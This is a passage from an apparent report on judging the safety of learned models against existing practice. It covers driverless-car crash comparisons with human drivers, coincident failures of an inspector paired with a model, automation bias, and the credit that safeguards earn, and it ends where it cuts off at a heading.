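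Engineers seldom run randomised trials, partly because serious failures are rare. If two methods are equally safe, a trial needs about 945 failures in total for an 80% chance of showing that the new method is at most 20% riskier. On the railway in the earlier example, with one death every five years, that would take about 4,700 years. Many engineering decisions also concern a single bridge or reactor, so there is nothing to allocate at random, and some regulators require evidence of safety before a new method enters service.

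Randomisation is practical when there are many similar units and a more frequent kind of failure to count. A railway converting 200 level crossings could randomly choose 100 to get learned models first, keep attendants at the other 100, and record missed obstructions at all of them. If the models and attendants each miss 50 obstructions per million crossing-hours, it would take about four years to show that the models are no more than 50% worse. If the models miss 60% fewer than the attendants, one year might be enough to show that they are better.

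## What have comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers found?

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles on ordinary streets for researchers to compare their crash record with that of human drivers, although nobody has assigned journeys to the two at random. This is the fullest comparison so far between a learned system in service and the people who do the same job. Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, which opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars combine learned models with conventional software, and staff can advise a car remotely in an unusual situation, so the results describe the whole service rather than the learned models alone.

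### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The most detailed outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The data on driverless crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the data on human drivers' crashes come from police records.

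These sources count different things. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about crashes that cause an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report those either. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

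| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed by all companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation on and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, have reported | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 203 crashes.

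Nearly all the chance variation comes from Waymo's side. A count of 64 has a 95% interval from about 49 to 82, which puts the reduction between 60% and 76%. The intervals in the next table also use only Waymo's counts:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Waymo's difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
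| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a 67% reduction overall, so an unusual mix of cities does not explain the overall result.

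The result depends heavily on a judgement about which crashes to count. The 736 crashes include 372 involving driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 would put Waymo's crash rate 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that Teoh and colleagues felt sure a person would have reported would put it 88% below. They also included 39 doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's rate.

Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if 139 of the 308 crashes left out of its count had been wrongly excluded. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes judged not reportable have a mention of the police in the federal data. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, its total would rise to about 113, and its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

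### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have published a series of comparisons. The largest in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo also updates its results online with the same general method. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts below are worked back from the company's published reductions:

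| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The company reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, where the cars have now driven 21 million miles. The poor early result there was probably due to chance.

The serious-injury figure is the least settled of the three. Waymo includes a crash in it only after a police report confirms how badly someone was hurt, and marks the case as unknown until then. If five more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86%.

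The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end collisions, the figures are 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS data, which stop in 2024, another vehicle hit the back of a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo hit the back of another vehicle twice.

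### Insurance claims

Insurance claims can be used to compare drivers without relying on police reports or a reader's judgement. Di Lillo and colleagues, working for the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Jang reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers.

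Some of that gap might come from the cars, since Waymo's fleet is modern and many human drivers have old vehicles without automatic emergency braking. The study therefore also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than this group. The newer human-driven cars had very roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average car, which accounts for little of Waymo's advantage.

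The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only two injury claims. If the average driver would have had about 25 over the same distance, the interval for the reduction runs from about 71% to 99%. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the calculation, because insurers' data are much less accessible than police records. Still, the result agrees with the crash studies, even though it relies on a different kind of record.

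### Crashes that people never report

More than half of American crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police, according to a government estimate that both IIHS and Waymo use. But driverless car companies face penalties for leaving out a crash they were required to report, so comparing the raw counts would make human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo assumes, from a national estimate, that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, and it raises the human injury-crash rate by 47% to correct for this. That estimate may not fit every city. Without the correction, the 82% reduction that Waymo reports would be 74%, so its cars would still have a lower rate than human drivers. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes. For airbag crashes, it has no reliable estimate of how many go unreported.

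Teoh and colleagues instead correct Waymo's crash count, by removing the crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. Real drivers are probably less conscientious than this reasonable person, so the corrected count may still include too many crashes.

Mismatched units can bias a comparison as much as missing reports. Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles, that is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds one crashed vehicle to Waymo's record, so the right baseline is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make Waymo's risk relative to human drivers look nearly twice as high.

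### Matching the streets

Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the IIHS study, so Teoh and colleagues removed motorway crashes and miles from the human data. They could not match the remaining streets as closely. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, though the police records omit the limit in about a quarter of cases. No source gives human mileage by speed limit, so nobody can convert those shares into crash rates.

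Collisions on slow streets tend to be less serious, which would probably make Waymo look safer on injuries. But busy city streets also have more crashes per mile than quiet suburban ones, which would probably make its crash rate look worse in a comparison with drivers across a whole urban area.

Estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco depend heavily on the area chosen. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo uses the county, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and gets 6.71. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure is about 4.6, still more than three times that of Teoh and colleagues.

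Waymo's baseline is the better match in principle, because its cars did drive in the denser districts. It also involves more modelling by a company with an interest in the result, although Waymo publishes the underlying data. A severe test combines the less favourable figure from each source. Waymo's own injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is 47% below the IIHS human rate. The same mismatched comparison across all cities gives 55%. Waymo's rate is still lower on this test, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about half to more than four fifths.

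Neither source adjusts for the time of day. Driving late at night is more dangerous, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This may be because Waymo does more of its driving at night, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair to it.

### Empty cars and tow trucks

Driverless cars sometimes travel with nobody inside to be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. People were injured, or may have been, in 6 of those 31 crashes and in 15 of the 33 crashes of cars with passengers. If crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo's injury crash rate would have been about 74% below the human rate instead of 81%.

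*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the same effect in crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) from several companies. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 66% of those with human drivers involved an injury, compared with 28% of those with driverless cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars carrying passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in severity. This adjustment is imperfect because cars carrying passengers may take different routes, and drive at different times, than empty cars returning to their depots.

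This bias does not affect counts of airbag crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is the same as its reduction in injury crashes, which suggests that empty cars explain little of the reduction in injury crashes. Having fewer people in cars is a benefit of the service if the purpose is to estimate a city's total injuries, but it is a flaw in the comparison if the purpose is to measure how well the system drives.

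Towing is a worse guide to severity. In the federal data, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Damage probably doesn't explain the difference, since it is usually the other vehicle that hits the automated car. Operators often send a tow truck because a knocked sensor prevents the car from driving itself. If every tow is treated as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. Counting only tows of the other vehicle leaves no serious reversing crashes.

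### Descriptions written by the operator

The companies write the crash descriptions that outside researchers read. To test whether this matters, Jang had a language model decide from the descriptions which vehicle had struck the other, then compared its answers with a separate data field that records where each vehicle was damaged. The damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7 of them. Although Jang had instructed the model to consider only the point of contact, its answers tended to follow the company's account.

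Teoh and colleagues also used the descriptions to decide who struck whom. Careful human readers may be less easily misled than a language model, but Teoh and colleagues did not test this. For rear-end crashes, Jang used the damage field instead of the descriptions and found that automated cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, that ratio is one to one by definition.

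That ratio could mislead if driverless cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them. However, IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The interval for that figure barely includes no difference, so it is weak evidence of an improvement, but it gives no sign that Waymo's braking causes more of these crashes.

Crash descriptions can also omit details. Jang found that they left out 18% of recorded airbag deployments and 7.5% of recorded injuries. Teoh and colleagues avoided missing airbag deployments by treating every recorded one as reportable. Even if incomplete descriptions had caused them to miss 18% of all reportable crashes, Waymo's total would rise only from 64 to 78, and its crash rate would still be 62% below the human rate.

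### Companies that do not publish their mileage

American law does not require operators to report how far their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo releases driverless mileage, so no one can know how often other companies' cars crash per mile. The IIHS study therefore also relies on Waymo's own mileage figure.

An early comparison suggests that other companies' records may be quite different. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used mileage that companies had reported to California to calculate crash rates in San Francisco, minor contacts included:

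| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Human Uber drivers | 139 million | 15.5 |
| Human ride-hail drivers, two other datasets | 5.4 million and 0.4 million | 36.2 and 50.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver | 9.2 million | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 1.0 million | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless (pilot and deployment) | 0.5 million and 0.3 million | 58.6 and 63.9 |

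Cars operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, crashed about four times as often as Waymo's cars or Uber drivers, but their crash rate was only slightly above the highest figure for human ride-hail drivers. The human rates differ threefold within one city, probably because they include different kinds of crash, so the table supports the contrast between the two companies better than any comparison with people. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars in October 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

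Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types. Jang compared crashes of driverless cars with a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious. The share involving a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. The single-vehicle result is firmer because the federal data provide a direct check on how the language model classified those crashes. The data allowed only a rough check of the result for turns, and that check did not always support it.

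A mix of crashes cannot show which side crashes more. The link between the two is

rate ratio for one type of crash = ratio of shares × overall rate ratio

Suppose the share of crashes that involve a single vehicle is 0.4 times as large for a company's driverless cars as for human drivers. If the cars crash at 0.32 times the human rate overall, as Waymo's did in the IIHS study, their single-vehicle crash rate is 0.13 times the human one. If they crash at three times the human rate overall, their single-vehicle crash rate is 1.2 times the human one, even though the share is the same.

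On the federal forms, Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. In Jang's data, selecting "none" gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. An analyst could easily publish results from these crashes as a finding about driverless cars in general. Even with the remote entries included, 79% of the crashes are Waymo's.

### Average drivers and attentive ones

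All the main results compare driverless cars with average human driving. Whether that is the right moral standard is a separate question, but a stricter standard is also hard to measure. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard to judge how its system handles particular conflicts. It cannot estimate a crash rate from the model because it lacks data on how many miles such drivers travel. Britain's "careful and competent driver" standard has the same problem.

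Suppose, purely for illustration, that impaired, distracted and reckless driving accounts for half of all crashes but only 10% of miles. The rest of human driving would then have about 2.26 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 in the IIHS study would still be 43% lower. For the rest of human driving to match Waymo's rate, that 10% of miles would have to account for about 72% of crashes. Better data on these proportions would be useful.

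### Can fatal crashes be compared yet?

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving as far as Waymo's would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

At the same human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It has three confirmed crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless there were others among the cases still marked unknown. The 95% interval for Waymo's fatal crash rate would lie below the human rate only if no more than one crash was fatal.

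The figure of six may also be too high for the streets where Waymo drives, because the human rate includes faster roads, where crashes are more often fatal. If the right figure were three, even a record of no deaths would be only borderline evidence. We therefore cannot yet compare deaths with confidence.

Waymo may soon have driven enough miles to show whether its rate of fatal crashes is lower than the human rate. If its true rate is half the human rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 560 million miles for an 80% chance of showing an improvement. The fleet covered close to 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 560 million around the end of 2027.

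Waymo also has indirect evidence from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each simulation, its system took the place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The test included only crashes that people had failed to avoid, so it could not show whether the system might cause deaths in situations people handle well.

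### New roads and new software

The results come from surface streets in a few warm American cities. Waymo has begun driving on freeways but leaves them out of its comparison because it has too few miles there, and none of its cities gets much snow. Success in Phoenix is some reason to expect success in a similar city, but it would be unwise to assume the same 82% reduction during a snowy winter in Boston.

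Software releases can also differ in risk, but Waymo pools them all because smaller groups would have too few crashes to give a clear result. If one version doubled the rate of injury crashes but was used for only 10 million miles, it would cause about seven extra crashes and raise the total by 4%. That increase would be too small to distinguish from chance in the published figures.

The IIHS data include too few crashes to show a trend. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 (16 crashes) to 1.18 in 2024 (47 crashes), but with so few crashes the drop could easily be due to chance. Teoh and colleagues doubt that their method can keep up as fleets grow and crashes increase, because someone has to read every crash description. They want operators to report monthly mileage by location, separating miles driven with and without a human driver. The federal reporting threshold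 introduced in 2025 should reduce the number of trivial incidents that researchers have to remove.

Extra taxi traffic could also cancel out the benefit of a lower crash rate per mile. At 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, Waymo would increase the total number of these crashes if fewer than 18 of every 100 miles it drove replaced human driving. The other miles might replace bus trips or walking, or be driven empty between passengers. None of these studies measures what share of the miles replaces human driving.

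## How does the risk change when the model works alongside the existing method?

Waymo's cars replace the driver, but many operators would keep the existing method and add a learned model. The combined error rates depend on how the operator connects the two and how often both fail on the same case.

### Four arrangements

An inspector and a model can work together on weld radiographs in several ways. The operator can act when either reports a defect, or only when both do. The model can screen every radiograph and pass the suspicious ones to the inspector, as in the weld study's hybrid. In a system that has to act by itself, such as a driverless train, the model can be in control, with a conventional safeguard able to override it.

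In the next table, *m* is the share of defects or hazards missed and *a* is the share of sound cases that raise a false alarm.

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either can raise the alarm | *m*(both) | *a*(inspector) + *a*(model) − *a*(both) |
| Both must agree | *m*(inspector) + *m*(model) − *m*(both) | *a*(both) |
| Model screens, inspector checks | *m*(model) + [1 − *m*(model)] × *c* | *a*(model) × *d* |
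| Model acts, safeguard can override | *m*(model) × *s* | *a*(model) + [1 − *a*(model)] × *t* |

When the model screens, *c* is the share of correctly flagged defects that the inspector dismisses, and *d* is the share of the model's false alarms that the inspector confirms. When the existing method is a safeguard, *s* is the probability that the safeguard fails when the model has missed a hazard, and *t* is the probability that it intervenes when there is no hazard and the model has not already intervened.

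In the 100-weld trial, the inspector missed 10 defects and the model missed 6, including 4 that both missed. Suppose they also read 1,000 sound welds, and the inspector raises false alarms on 20 and the model on 50, including 5 that both flag.

| Arrangement | Missed, of 100 defects | False alarms, of 1,000 sound welds | Radiographs the inspector reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 10 | 20 | 1,100 |
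| Model alone | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| Either can raise the alarm | 4 | 65 | 1,100 |
| Both must agree | 12 | 5 | 1,100 |
| Model screens, inspector checks | 12 | 5 | 144 |

Screening saves most of the inspector's time, but like the hybrid in the weld study, it can miss more defects than either reader alone. Using a second reader reduces misses only by adding alarms.

### Errors that coincide

If the two sets of misses were independent, the inspector and the model would both miss 10% × 6% = 0.6% of defects. In the trial they both missed 4%, nearly seven times as many. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the misses fell at random among the 100 welds, four or more would coincide only about once in 1,400 trials. The general formula is

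P(both miss) = *m*(inspector) × *m*(model) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the model and the inspector tend to miss the same defects. Here it is 0.034, so it accounts for most of the 0.04 probability that both miss a defect. The model missed 40% of the defects that the inspector missed, but only about 2% of those that the inspector found.

Software engineers met the same problem when separate teams wrote several versions of one program in the hope that the versions would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, explained why coincident failures are to be expected. Let *θ*(*x*) be the difficulty of input *x*, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. Even if the teams never communicate, and their programs fail independently on any given input, the result over all inputs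 is

P(both fail) = (average *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, if one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

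Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The results clearly showed that the versions did not fail independently. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to any particular combination.

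An inspector and a model work in very different ways, so they are closer to the case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989), where each development method has its own difficulty function. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two functions. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) treats a person and a computer aid as a diverse pair of this kind.

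A few hard welds are enough to explain the trial's result. This invented example has 1,000 defective welds:

| Defective welds | Number | Missed by inspector | Missed by model | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Ordinary | 900 | 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 40.2 |

The misses are independent within each row, but the totals match the trial's 10%, 6% and 4%. Some cracks are hard to detect for both the inspectors and the classifier because they leave almost no trace on the image. Training can further increase the overlap in misses, since a classifier that learns from inspectors' labels also learns to pass the kinds of crack they missed.

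The covariance can also be negative. Suppose half the defects are cracks and half are pores. The inspector misses 2% of cracks and 18% of pores, and the model misses 11% of cracks and 1% of pores. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 6%, but if their errors are independent within each type, they both miss only 0.2% of defects. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. An operator who has measured the miss rates by type can limit the joint miss rate without that assumption. The pair cannot both miss more cracks than the inspector misses or more pores than the model misses, so the joint miss rate is at most 1.5%.

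The most accurate model is not always the best one to pair with the existing method. If a model that read ultrasonic data missed 9% of defects, but only 1% of defects were missed by both the model and the inspector, the joint miss rate would fall from 4% to 1%. However, Littlewood and colleagues warn that even when the sensors are different, design faults in the software that processes their signals may not be independent.

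Pairing two copies of one model does little to reduce risk, because they give the same answer to the same input. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, discusses training each copy on different data or in a different order. It describes the effect as unpredictable and says developers would have to test every version again. Incomplete requirements or wrong training data could still make all the versions fail together (a common-cause failure).

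### The inspector may not perform as before

Suppose the inspector in the 100-weld trial worked without seeing the model's answers. In service, the inspector might see the model's marks on the image before deciding. At best, the inspector would accept every correct mark and still find the 2 defects that only the model missed, leaving the 4 that both missed. An inspector who treated every unmarked image as sound would miss 6, the same as the model alone. If the inspector also dismissed the marks on half of the 6 defects that only the inspector had missed in the trial, the total would be 9, one fewer than the inspector missed without the model.

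Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output, or its silence, in place of one's own judgement. Much of the experimental evidence comes from mammography, where readers also search images for rare and sometimes faint signs. In the main experiment in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers examined 60 cases with computer prompts. Half the cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the computer had failed to mark correctly. Another 19 readers examined the same cases without prompts and found a larger share of the cancers, with the greatest difference for those the computer had not marked correctly. Because the computer failed far more often than it would in normal use, the experiment is better evidence that the bias exists than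 of how much harm it does.

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without computer prompts. A standard analysis had found no net effect on detection, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, but the reanalysis found opposite effects within that average. Prompts raised detection of the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Among the six best readers, they lowered detection of the difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7). The result for the best readers needs confirmation, because there were only six of them and the researchers chose the groups after seeing the data.

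Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 test cases. Even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, choosing the right grade in 46% of those cases compared with 82% when it was correct. Inexperienced radiologists had a larger drop, from 80% to 20%.

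A model also changes the mix of cases the inspector sees. Suppose 2% of welds are defective, and the model flags 94% of defects and 6.5% of sound welds. Out of 1,000 welds it flags about 83, of which only 19 are defective. Adelard warns that operators may start to ignore even genuine alarms from a system that raises many false ones. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* suggests that radiologists' misinterpretation of computer results may explain why many studies found no significant gain in accuracy.

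The 917 welds that the model does not flag contain about one defect. An inspector who still reads them all will almost never find anything, and people are worse at finding rare targets. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Trained inspectors might do better, but an operator should not assume that their miss rate stays the same when defects become much rarer.

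Inspectors who rely on the model also get less practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If relying on a model does weaken inspectors' skills, the loss matters most when the model is out of service and the operator depends on the inspector alone.

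### How much credit does a safeguard earn?

Adelard considers it very unlikely that developers can build enough confidence in an AI component by itself, so the safety case has to rest mainly on the system around it. A simple safeguard, such as a mechanical stop, can prevent a valve from opening too far, whatever the model commands. Engineers can test the stop without knowing how the model works.

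For a safeguard that shuts down a plant when it nears a dangerous state,

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the safeguard fails on a demand

Each approach to a dangerous state counts as a demand on the safeguard. Suppose the old controller causes one demand every 10 years, and the safeguard fails on 1 demand in 1,000. The plant then has one accident in 10,000 years on average. If a learned controller causes a demand every month and the safeguard's failure rate stays the same, the average becomes one accident in about 83 years, which is 120 times the risk.

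Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that an independent safety function can make an AI controller's errors mainly a reliability problem, because the errors then cause unnecessary shutdowns instead of accidents. The calculation shows that this argument also needs a limit on how often the controller causes a demand on the safety function. Their design helps to limit these demands with a monitor that checks the state of the plant in every control cycle and returns control to the old control logic if necessary.

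Some plants have no separate safety function, so the monitor and the old logic have to keep the plant safe together. Winther and Fredriksen say that engineers must then support three claims:

- The monitor detects a departure from set limits and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old logic from doing so.

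If the monitor fails to hand over in time 1 time in 100, and the old logic fails to recover from 1 handover in 200, the combination fails about 1 time in 67. The old logic's service record may also be misleading, because it covers situations that arose under the old logic's own control, whereas the model may hand over a plant that is already close to its limits and changing fast.

A person who takes over would face the same difficulty, with less time to understand what had happened. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, point out that handing control back to a human operator is sometimes impracticable or unethical. An emergency handover should not be counted as reducing risk unless trials show that people can respond in the time available.

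To claim that a safeguard fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, engineers need evidence from demands like those it will face. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence in that claim requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 requires ten times as many. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B had a target of 1 in 10,000, but the regulator accepted 1 in 1,000. If the learned controller produces faster or more complicated emergencies than the old one, tests based on the old emergencies do not justify the same claim about the safeguard.

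Engineers also have to look for causes that could defeat the model and the safeguard together. Suppose a camera with a learned model misses 1 obstruction in 1,000 at a level crossing, and a separate radar misses 1 in 100. If a tenth of the camera's misses happen when snow covers both sensors, both miss about 1 obstruction in 9,200, instead of the 1 in 100,000 expected if their misses were independent. Separate software and power supplies would not prevent this, but a heater on the radar might.

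*Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* shows that when one channel uses software and the other only hardware, engineers can calculate a cautious limit on the rate of joint failures without assuming independence. They need the software's overall failure rate and information about how the hardware's failure probability varies between demands. The simplest limit multiplies the software's failure rate by the hardware's failure probability on the worst kind of demand. If a learned model fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and a hardware safeguard fails on at most 1 in 50 demands of any kind, both fail together on at most 1 in 50,000 demands.

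A monitor that itself depends on machine learning deserves less credit for reducing risk. The National Academies recommend giving each learned component a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. But estimates of the detector's error rate are valid only if the novelties used in testing represent those it will encounter later, and nobody can check this before deployment. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors. It also says engineers should not treat a model's confidence score as a probability or use it in reliability calculations.

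Tight limits are easier to enforce as a safeguard, but they can remove the benefit of using a learned model. Adelard warns that extra spurious shutdowns could do the same. Even if every possible output is safe, the operator still has to show that the model is useful because, as Adelard notes, a random number generator with the same limits would also avoid an immediate hazard.

An operator therefore cannot assume that the existing method's past error rate applies to the combined system. The inspector's 10% miss rate is for reading every radiograph without help. To find the new rate, the operator has to test inspectors while they use the model, as the MASAI trial did with radiologists. In a random set of 100 defects, the model would miss only about 6, which is too few to show what inspectors do when it misses one. The operator could collect more defects that the model misses, mix them into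 several months of ordinary work, and weight the results by how often such misses occur. Repeating the test later would show whether inspectors had come to rely on the model or lost some of their skill.

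## Is it enough to be safer than existing practice?

Suppose an operator tests inspectors working with the model they will use in service, and together they miss fewer defects than the inspectors did alone. GAMAB would generally allow the change, and ALARP might require further risk reduction. Regardless of the law, people can still ask whether lower risk is a good enough reason to adopt the model. Most of the published debate is about driverless cars, but much of it also applies to other learned models.

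### The case for adopting a safer replacement

The argument that being safer is enough starts from the premise that harm counts equally whichever method causes it, so a death caused by a software error is as bad as one caused by a tired driver. The second premise is that delay allows the existing method to keep causing harm. If the replacement would cause less harm in total, each month of delay does more harm than a month of using the replacement. The operator should therefore adopt it, even though it will sometimes fail.

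Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, argue in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that deaths keep accumulating during delay. They count 39,345 deaths on American roads in 2024, or about 108 a day, and their main precedent is the airbag. Frontal airbags saved an estimated 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017, but airbags had also killed about 320 people by the start of 2009. A rule that airbags must never kill anyone would have led to far more deaths than it prevented. Manufacturers still redesigned airbags to prevent those deaths, even though airbags saved far more people than they killed.

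The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the states' highway safety offices, took a similar view after the IIHS study of Waymo's crashes came out. In GHSA's statement, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), chief executive Jonathan Adkins said that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard". He wanted people to judge driverless cars on data from millions of miles and not on a single viral video. He also said that safety officials need the means to monitor the cars and respond to new problems. Adkins was right to reject perfection as the standard, but he did not suggest a figure for how much better than a human driver the cars should be.

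### What waiting could cost

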